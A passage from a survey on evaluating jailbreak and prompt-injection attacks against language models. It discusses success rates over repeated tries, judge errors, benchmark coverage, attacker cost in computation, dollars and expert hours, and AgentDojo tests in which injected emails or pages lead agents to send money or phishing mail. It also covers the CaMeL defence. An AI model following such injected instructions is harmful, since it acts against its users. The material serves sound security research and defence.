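Researchers also differ in how many chances they give an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 comparison in which a method that varied only the model's generation settings succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for gradient search. The first method produced 392 responses to each request and submitted the best one, while gradient search produced one final response. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the 2023 comparison to judging two medical treatments by survival after two years for one and three years for the other.

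They then tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 each of the 160 requests 50 times, with no attack and the randomness setting turned up high. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two evaluations didn't use identical judges, and some of the 83% probably came from requests that were harmless to begin with. Still, a researcher who gives a new jailbreak 50 tries per request should show that it succeeds more often than sending the plain request 50 times.

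Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect with more plainly harmful requests. When they sent Llama 2 each of 50 requests once, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, with the same wording and an ordinary default setting for randomness, the success rate rose to 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. After reading the responses, they informally estimated the rate at about 42%. By that estimate, keyword matching was wrong about more than half of the requests, but the model did have a weakness that the single-response test had missed.

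The number of tries allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, rewriting had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 responses, while the fictional scenario had a rate of 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the fictional scenario's rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. The change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

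### The best version of an attack and all versions together

Most attacks have settings that the attacker can change, and papers often report only the best combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured what such reports omit. They tested two families of attack on small open models with 100 requests from HarmBench. In one, another language model revised the prompt for up to three rounds, using one of three persuasive approaches. In the other, the attacker taught the target a letter code and sent the request in that code. They tested 36 combinations of settings for this second family.

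| Attack and target model | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised prompts, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Revised prompts, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Letter code, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Letter code, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Letter code, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best setting's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points below the share of requests that at least one setting could unlock. A headline figure can overstate how well the attack typically works, since most of the 36 letter codes hardly worked at all, and understate the danger from an attacker willing to try them all.

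However, part of the gap may come from the number of tries. An attacker who tried every letter code had 36 chances at each request, while one who used only the best code had one. To measure how much the variety of codes contributed, the researchers would need to compare these results with 36 tries using the best code.

### Repeated attempts

Several public trackers now report the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which avoids some of this confusion. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, tries single-message and longer jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, a single attempt at the chemical weapons requests had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 2.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

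An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For Gemini 4 Neon, ten attempts give 1 − 0.943^10, or about 44%.

| Model | One attempt, measured | Ten attempts, calculated | A hundred attempts, calculated |
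|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |

The last two columns are illustrations, not predictions, because real attempts are rarely independent. If 5.7% of the requests always succeeded against a model and the rest never did, the score would be 5.7% whether each request was tried once or a thousand times. Most models probably fall between this case and the formula. When requests differ in difficulty but repeated attempts at each one are independent, the formula always overestimates the score.

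An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that the success rate over many attempts can rise even when the single-attempt rate barely changes. As they increased the randomness of Llama 2's responses, the single-response success rate stayed at about 20% at all but the highest settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave many others that had almost no chance before a small chance on each try, and 49 tries were often enough for one to succeed.

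The evidence is mixed on whether different versions of an attack succeed independently of one another. With one round of revision, the three persuasive approaches succeeded against Mistral-7B 19%, 17% and 24% of the time. If they had been independent, at least one would have succeeded for 49% of requests, and the measured figure was 48%. The letter codes tried on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 2.7% of the time on average. With 36 independent tries at that rate, at least 62% of requests would have had a success, but only 43% did, so the codes must often have worked on the same requests.

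Success rates vary even more between attackers than between requests. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, about 2.8% of which broke a model. The average participant sent over 1,200 messages and, according to the formula, should have been almost certain to succeed at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Many of the others may have sent just a few messages and given up, but the overall rate is still a poor guide to what any one attacker can do. It also can't be compared directly with the tracker's benchmark scores, because the competition counts each message as an attempt, while the benchmark includes attacks that take several messages.

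Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure. A company can lower their chances by suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests, as Evtimov and colleagues suggested for older systems. The effort behind each attempt varies, which is one reason *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost.

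### A benchmark built to measure its own errors

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, from an industry consortium that develops AI tests, addresses many of these problems directly. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe its first full run in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open models. They sent each request first as it stood and then in versions altered by known attacks. The main result is the difference between the two conditions, which they call the resilience gap:

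resilience gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

Unlike many earlier scores, this one separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary behaviour. A group of language models acts as the judge, rating separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives real help. In most categories, a response counts as unsafe if it gets the top rating on either question. The team chose the target models by number of downloads, to avoid picking ones that would produce a particular result.

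The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, sends a single prompt and can't try again after a refusal. The benchmark leaves out longer conversations, images and agents. MLCommons lets only approved reviewers see the attack prompts, so that developers can't train their models to pass. JailbreakBench, by contrast, had made its prompts public so that anyone could repeat a result. Keeping the prompts secret protects the test for longer, but most outsiders then can't check the score themselves.

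Unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Role play was the most effective type of attack, with 35.7% unsafe responses, while codes and unusual characters were much less effective. The team chose requests that at least two of 12 models answered unsafely but most of the others handled safely, which left room for attacks to raise the unsafe rate. These rates therefore don't describe harmful requests in general.

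Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had recognised the jailbreaks and refused, the models had failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge had failed to understand the responses.

They also measured the judge's errors on 859 human-labelled responses. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and largely agreed on which were unsafe, and one reviewer labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

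These error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own responses. By the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge with these rates would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if every response were safe, but the benchmark reported 18.65% under attack. The mismatch is larger for unaltered requests. In the violent crime category, the judge flagged three of the 192 responses to these requests (1.56%). At the measured error rate, it would have flagged about 70 safe ones. The judge was evidently far more accurate on these responses than on the labelled set, probably because plain refusals are easy to recognise.

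This matters for the resilience gap, because Maple and colleagues report that responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If the judge wrongly flags more safe responses under attack, some of the 7.57 points come from the judge's errors rather than from weakened safeguards. They warn that such errors may not cancel out, advise against reading the percentages as precise, and mainly grade each model relative to a reference model. They also withheld each model's results by category until they can state a margin of error. Few jailbreak papers publish enough about their judge for readers to detect such a problem.

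### Attacks that no benchmark covers

Even a perfectly measured score applies only to the attacks in the test. In a May 2026 audit of benchmark coverage, Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a grid of four goals and six kinds of technique. Together, HarmBench and two benchmarks for agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered at most six of the 24 cells, and HarmBench shared no cells with the other two. JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AdvBench (the list of requests that Nguyen's team used) covered no additional cells.

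None of the six benchmarks tested attacks that make a service slow or expensive, although one published attack made a model produce 46 times as much text as normal. The benchmarks also did not test whether instructions planted in a document can make a model produce harmful content, as opposed to making an agent take a harmful action.

The figure of 25% makes coverage look worse than it is. The six covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types that the team identified, and the team found no attacks for five of the 24 cells. The benchmarks cover one of those five, so the boundaries between cells are open to argument. The audit also leaves out private tests. Iyer and colleagues reply that counting attack types measures what researchers like to study, not what threatens users. That is a fair point, but their grid doesn't measure threats to users either.

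A single score that combines several benchmarks still has these gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common jailbreak techniques. The index measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. That may help someone choose a chatbot, but a model could score higher by answering more harmless questions without resisting attacks any better. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separately reporting the amount of help given, its severity, the resources used and the sensitivity to settings.

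### What high and low scores can prove

Attack success rate has become an abstract metric, as robust accuracy did, because papers compete on it without saying which attacker it represents. It also lacks robust accuracy's main advantage, which was that a second laboratory could check the result. When two jailbreak papers report different rates for the same attack, the difference may come from the requests, the judge, the number of tries or the settings. Unlike a weak search for image changes, which can only make a model look safer than it is, a bad jailbreak test can also make it look more dangerous.

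If a person has confirmed that a model gave real help with a request it should have refused, the model is vulnerable, regardless of how the researchers chose the attack or how many tries it took. The attack success rate then gives some idea of how widespread the problem is. Without that check, even a 96% success rate may mean only that the model translated the question instead of answering it.

A low score proves much less. The attacks may have been old, the model may not have understood them, the judge may have missed successes, or an attacker with more tries might have got through. An adaptive attack might also have succeeded, as one did against GPT-5 Mini after every static attack had failed. A developer can learn from a low score that certain known attacks, in the form tested, mostly fail against the current version of the model. That is still worth knowing, because anyone can copy a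 jailbreak from a forum.

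## Whether the attacker's cost should count

An attack success rate counts a jailbreak that worked on the first message the same as one that took a week of computing. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Nasr and colleagues allowed ample computation when they attacked the 12 defences because they wanted to know whether anyone could break them at all. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that capping an attacker's computation is not meaningful. The case for this position is that anyone can rent a powerful computer for a day, so a defence that a day of computing can break protects nothing worth more than the rent.

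Others reply that security engineers have long rated systems by the effort needed to break them. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, call this effort the work factor and say that tests of language models have no comparable measure. In their example, two models are asked for an article that defames a well-known person. One writes it on the first attempt, the other only on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both models get an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues think developers should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than expect perfect robustness.

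### Whether a defence is sound and whom it stops

These positions mostly address different questions. An attack with unlimited computation tests whether a defence is sound, while the cost of the attack shows whom the defence stops. A bicycle lock that an angle grinder cuts in two minutes is not sound, but it stops thieves who have no grinder or can't risk two minutes of noise. Similarly, a jailbreak that costs $1,000 per answer would be too expensive for a spammer, who needs thousands of answers, but might not deter someone who needs a single answer to build a weapon.

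Cryptographers can use the work factor with some confidence because they can calculate much of it. An attacker who has to try every possible key needs twice as many tries for each extra bit in the key, and experts have spent decades looking for shortcuts. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a chatbot. If a tester breaks one in seven hours, the job takes at most seven hours, and somebody else may know a way that takes five minutes. The measured effort is therefore an upper limit on the true work factor. A weak attack makes the measurement too high, just as weak searches for adversarial examples once made image classifiers look robust.

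Measuring cost can't replace adaptive testing. The search that attacked MELON worked better once it was given the defence's design, and a record of the computation used would not have explained the improvement. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore go too far when they call incomplete cost accounting the core problem behind the inflated claims for the 12 defences.

### How researchers began to measure cost

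Image researchers could mostly ignore the attacker's compute because their attacks needed little of it. Searching for adversarial text takes much more compute, which can make a weak defense look secure. In *Baseline Defenses* (2023), Neel Jain and colleagues tested filters that reject unnatural text and attacked one adaptively. Their attacks had low success rates even against Vicuna, a model with little safety training. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues write that these results created "a false sense of security", because stronger adaptive attacks get past such filters.

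Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks by how natural their text was and how much computation they took. To measure naturalness, they counted how often each token follows another in a large collection of ordinary text and computer code. A stretch of eight tokens contains seven neighbouring pairs. If P₁ to P₇ are the probabilities of the second token in each pair given the first, then

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

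If every probability is one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Gibberish contains pairs that hardly ever occur in real text, so its perplexity is much higher. The filter rejected any message containing a stretch with perplexity above 38,276, a limit that accepted 99.9% of natural text.

The team adapted five attacks to this filter and ran them on ten open models. The most successful was a random search that swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that help. It succeeded 89% of the time on average without the filter and 82% after the team adapted it to the filter, and it also used the least computation. An attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request in natural language succeeded only 13% of the time in both conditions. The adapted gibberish attacks still beat attacks designed to read naturally, although researchers had often dismissed gibberish attacks as impractical because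 a filter would catch them.

Boreiko and colleagues judged naturalness mainly with a table of token pairs rather than with the language model itself, partly because looking up a pair takes an attacker almost no computation, whereas running the model on every trial takes a lot. They warned that a filter based on the model might seem stronger only because attacking it takes more computation, not because it is more robust. The defences that failed in 2018 had also scored well by obstructing the attacker's search. Any measure of the attacker's effort has this weakness, because a developer can improve the score by making the model take more effort to test.

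### Counting operations and counting calls

Ehghaghi and colleagues made computation their main measure in June 2026. Passing text through a language model takes roughly

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to write an answer of 250 tokens. The team added up the operations for everything an attack involves, including the target's answers, gradient calculations, any second model that writes prompts, and the judge model. It then recorded the average computation per request at the point where half of the requests had succeeded, with at most ten steps per request. The figures below are in trillions of operations.

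| Target model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of chat training | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
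| Tulu 3, after its last stage | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

Some of these differences barely show in the success rates. Templates eventually succeeded on 99% of requests to the small Qwen2.5 model and 94% to the larger one, but needed almost three times as much computation on the larger one. Tulu 3 became easier to break in the later stages of its training. Extra safety training increased the computation needed to attack Qwen3 by rewriting or templates, but it also raised the success rate of gradient search from 36% to 67%. The computation needed to break a single model also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

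However, computation is a poor measure of resistance when models differ in size. The larger Qwen2.5 model has 14 times as many parameters as the smaller one, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as many operations. Gradient search took 20 times as many operations on the larger model, but most of that increase would have appeared even if the larger model were no harder to attack. When a company hosts the model, the company performs the operations and the attacker pays whatever the company charges.

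Including the judge also makes attacks that need little compute appear to need much more. At the study's typical text lengths, a judge with 8 billion parameters uses about 32 trillion operations to check one response, eight times as many as a target of the same size uses to write it. One step of gradient search on such a target therefore takes about seven times as much compute as one template attempt if the judge is included, and about fifty times as much if it isn't. A real attacker might read the response instead of running a judge. Gradient search also often runs for 500 steps, while the limit here is ten, so "not reached" doesn't mean that the attack would fail if it ran longer.

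Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the model under attack instead. They reason that each call gives the company that runs the model another chance to notice the attacker, whereas computation on the attacker's own machine doesn't. Let K be the number of calls after the first one, and N the maximum allowed. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

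A success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through the allowed calls scores 0.95, and one on the last call scores 0.8. The average over all requests is a success rate with a penalty for using more calls.

In their October 2026 tests on three small models, the penalty lowered the success rate of gradient search by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. On Vicuna, the rate fell from 54% to about 45%. The penalty did not lower the success rate of an attack that sends a single persuasive message. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 60% to 48% on one model, from 31% to 24.8% on another and from 17% to 13.6% on the third.

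The rewriting attack's new scores are all exactly four fifths of its old ones, because the attack always ran for its full 20 rounds and every success therefore received the maximum penalty, however early the successful prompt had appeared. The penalty also depends on each attack's own limit, so 20 rounds of rewriting lowered the score as much as 250 steps of gradient search would have. This makes the score unsuitable for comparing the effort the two attacks require. Gradient search also requires the model's parameters, so an attacker would normally run it on a private copy, where no company could notice the calls.

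### Cost per success

A simpler measure needs no penalty. Suppose an attacker tries many requests, spends an average budget b on each and succeeds on a share s of them. Then

cost per success = b / s

Two attacks can have the same attack success rate but need very different numbers of queries. If both succeed half the time, but one uses 10 queries per request and the other 1,000, they use an average of 20 and 2,000 queries per success.

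The formula also works with published success rates. At the single-attempt rates that Gray Swan measured for chemical weapons requests, an attacker would need about 18 attempts per success against Gemini 4 Neon and 71 against GPT-6.2 Astra. Converting these figures into money would also require the price of an attempt.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used cost per success to evaluate a defence that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation. The defence multiplied this cost by between 3.1 and 122 against seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages or rounds.

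The highest multiplier is based on only two successes, since the attack worked on 1.7% of the 120 requests the team tested. With one more success and the same average budget, the multiplier would have been about 81. When a defence works well, the cost per success depends on a few successful attacks, so it needs a margin of error more than most measures do.

The multipliers also don't show which attack takes the least effort, because Miah and colleagues measured some budgets in messages and others in attempts or rounds of search. Yet the easiest attack determines how much effort it takes to break the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, observe that attacks which reword a whole prompt usually need fewer queries and less computation than attacks that search token by token. If a developer makes gradient search take ten times as much effort but leaves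 an easier rewording attack alone, a sensible attacker will use the rewording attack and need no more effort than before.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimates the attacker's cost in dollars. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, covers universal jailbreaks, meaning those that succeed on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

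For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team first tried every candidate on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72. The table gives the results for the four flagship models of July 2026.

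| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average spent per universal jailbreak | Expected cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

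FAR.AI's headline was that two of the four models broke for under $300 each. This refers to the average, which is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, however, so Timm and colleagues also estimated how much someone would spend by trying candidates in random order and stopping at the first universal jailbreak:

expected cost = c × [8 + q × (103 − 8)] × T × D

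Here c is the price of one attempt. The attacker gives each candidate a quick test on eight requests, and only the share q that pass go on to a full test of 103. If one candidate in ten passes, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103. T is the number of candidates the attacker can expect to try before one passes both tests, and D is a correction for near-duplicates. Without the quick test, the estimates rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, again excluding biology.

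To calculate D, the team compares the building blocks in each pair of successful jailbreaks. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of blocks they share, divided by the number that appear in either one, ignoring blocks that every candidate contains. For k equally reliable jailbreaks with an average overlap of r,

D = 1 + (k − 1) × r

If ten jailbreaks have nothing in common, D is 1 and the estimate stays the same. If they share half their blocks on average, D is 5.5. If all ten have the same blocks, D is 10 and they count as a single discovery.

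Whether D belongs in an expected cost is debatable. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes equally soon, on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense for an attacker who starts with a different set of candidates and may not have the one idea that works. Near-duplicates are also easier for a developer to fix, since one repair may stop them all. Including D affects the headline finding that Gemini's expected cost is above $300 in every domain, but not the ranking, which stayed the same when the team varied the other assumptions.

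FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and the team found none that was universal in biology for that model.

Even the good result in biology is uncertain. A response counted as a success only if three automated checks agreed. Human reviewers labelled a sample of biology responses and found that the checks had missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the required 75%. The checks probably miss fewer of the clearest successes, since ten biology jailbreaks did qualify against the older Grok 4.3. Still, missed successes make a model look more expensive to break than it is.

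The $14,200 figure is a statistical limit, not a price anyone paid. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would. Finding one that works would then cost at least $14,200 by this method, though another method could be much cheaper.

The team also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed a static test. It was harder than most because the team built new combinations of known techniques instead of copying old prompts, but Nasr and colleagues had shown that models can pass static tests and still fail against an adaptive attack. The low prices for Grok and Gemini are good evidence that those models are weak, but the high prices for Claude and GPT show only that attacking them with random combinations of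 known techniques would be expensive.

### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long.

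The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as an improvement between model generations, but the figure comes from one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended domains. The Institute found much less progress in other domains and at some companies, and universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. The Institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

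The 40-fold difference also arises partly because the experts broke the older model with a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. If they had published that attack, the next person might have needed only a few minutes as well.

Later figures are similar but too scattered to show a trend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a leader of the Institute's red team says that breaking the latest models takes about 30 minutes for some companies' models and five hours for others'. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship at the end of June. The two tests may not have covered the same model or set the same standard for success, but they suggest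 that skilled people can succeed where ready-made combinations fail.

Expert time can also be much cheaper than FAR.AI's limit suggests. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, seven hours of work costs $1,400, about a tenth of $14,200. The two figures come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but they show why the high cost of one method shouldn't be taken as the cost of breaking a model.

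Hours spent on an attack are hard to compare because testers differ in skill. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. FAR.AI's results show how much experience can matter. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. FAR.AI's dollar estimates cover only what the AI companies charge for the attempts, not the expert's pay or the work of building the toolkit, so an attacker starting from nothing would spend more.

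### When attackers share

The cost of finding a jailbreak matters less once other people can use it. If finding it costs F and each use costs u, then after n uses

cost per use = F / n + u

If a jailbreak takes $5,000 of work to find and people use it 1,000 times, each use costs $5 plus the price of the query. Universal jailbreaks are especially easy to share because the same one works for many requests.

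Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The team then tried three attacks that they estimated would take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain. The quickest, which somebody had posted on social media for use against an earlier DeepSeek model, succeeded every time without any changes.

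A company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak after discovering it, which limits how often people can use it. The developer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. For a hosted model, the time a company takes to notice and fix a jailbreak may therefore matter as much as the time an attacker takes to find one, but none of these cost measures includes the company's response time.

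Automation also reduces the effort needed to find jailbreaks. According to The Star, the Institute's team broke another model with a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of questions and prompts. FAR.AI's toolkit assembled its 1,000 random candidates without an expert choosing among them. As such tools improve and spread, an unchanged model becomes easier to break, so any estimate of the effort required should include the date it was made.

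Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by one model may try others. If several models can give the help the attacker wants, the effort required depends on the model that is easiest to break. A strong defence on one model then mainly prevents misuse of capabilities that the other models lack.

The AI Security Institute still sees value in making attacks harder. It expects capabilities that only the best models have today to become cheaper and more widely available, including in systems without good safeguards. Meanwhile, strong defences on the leading models can delay misuse and give governments and others time to prepare. A defence can serve this purpose without being sound, as long as it holds long enough against the people who would do the most harm. But one that experts can break in a few hours is a weak barrier against a well-funded group.

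The industry may soon rate individual jailbreaks in a way that separates how hard they are to find from how hard they are to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has proposed a scheme modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It would grade a jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that took months to find but that anyone can paste into a chat window would count as easy to deploy, whereas a score based on the effort of finding it would make the model look secure.

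## Whether prompt injection is tested on a model or on a whole system

A jailbreak produces text, so a tester needs little more than the model and a judge to assess its output. Prompt injection does most of its damage through an agent's tools, and how much damage it can do depends on which tools the agent has, what the user asked for and what the surrounding software allows. Testers can include these factors or leave them out.

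*PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for evaluating prompt injection, sorts existing benchmarks into two groups. In a text test, a model gets a task such as answering a question about a document that contains an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the model follows that instruction, for example by printing a phrase the attacker chose. In an agent test, the model works with tools such as email or a bank account, and the attack succeeds if the model takes an action the attacker wanted.

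Text tests are easier to run because agent tests often need a complicated setup. But a model that prints a stray phrase may have no way to do harm, and an agent that starts to follow an injection may fail to finish the task or be stopped by a rule.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the agent test on which Nasr's team later broke many of the twelve defences they studied. Most earlier prompt injection benchmarks had no tools. One gave the model a single prepared tool result, so it didn't test how an agent plans. A general agent benchmark used a language model to simulate the tools and judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected that approach because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the simulator.

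AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment has a state, such as the emails in an inbox or the payments from an account, and tools that read or change it. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same environment:

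(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

The injection sits somewhere the agent will look while doing the user's task, such as an email or a web page. When the agent has finished, a short program inspects the state. If the money has gone to the attacker, the attack worked, and nobody needs a judge model to decide. AgentDojo reports three scores:

usefulness = share of user tasks completed when there is no attack

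usefulness under attack = share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker

attack success rate = share of test cases in which the agent completes the attacker's task

If the attacker succeeds in 10% of cases and the user gets a clean result in 50%, in the other 40% the attack fails but the user still doesn't get a clean result.

In 2024, a generic injection succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it used the correct names of the user and the model, but in only about 23% when it used a wrong name. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read, but never on a travel task that required two unrelated harmful actions. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker models couldn't complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

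One simple defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. Before reading any untrusted text, the agent chose the tools it would need and lost access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, would keep the tool for reading them and lose the one for sending them. This defence can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, as in 17% of the test cases, or when the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next.

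Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks adapted to each defence, because they didn't want it to become a static benchmark. Hofer and colleagues count over 900 task combinations in it as of 2026. But many of the researchers who adopted it kept using the attack that came with it.

### What a few days of new attacks changed

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much this matters in a blog post, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo, extended it, and released the code as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

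They tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that resisted AgentDojo's attacks best. Together with testers from the UK's AI Security Institute, they developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the details of each environment.

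CAISI also added more serious attacker tasks, including running an unknown program on the user's computer and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet, and the agent often carried them out. Across five attacker tasks, from sending a harmless email to a ransom scheme, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt at every task had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have brought the average to almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. An average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a stolen set of files, even though the theft does the victim more harm.

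This was nine months before *The Attacker Moves Second*, so anyone who followed the US government's work on agents already had a clear example of a static test that missed most of the danger.

### Rules outside the model

In 2025, Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, a defence that doesn't require the model to recognise an injection. Its developers included Nicholas Carlini and two of AgentDojo's creators, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr. CaMeL extends the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models.

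*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and TechSpot describe how CaMeL works. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, without access to the contents of emails, web pages or other untrusted text. A quarantined model extracts information from that text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks that record before any sensitive action.

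Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The planning model writes a program with three steps: open the file, have the quarantined model find the payee and the amount, and send the payment. An injection in the file can't add a fourth step, because the program was written before the file was opened. It could still make the quarantined model return the wrong payee. But the software records that the payee's name came from an untrusted file, so it can block the payment or ask the user to approve it.

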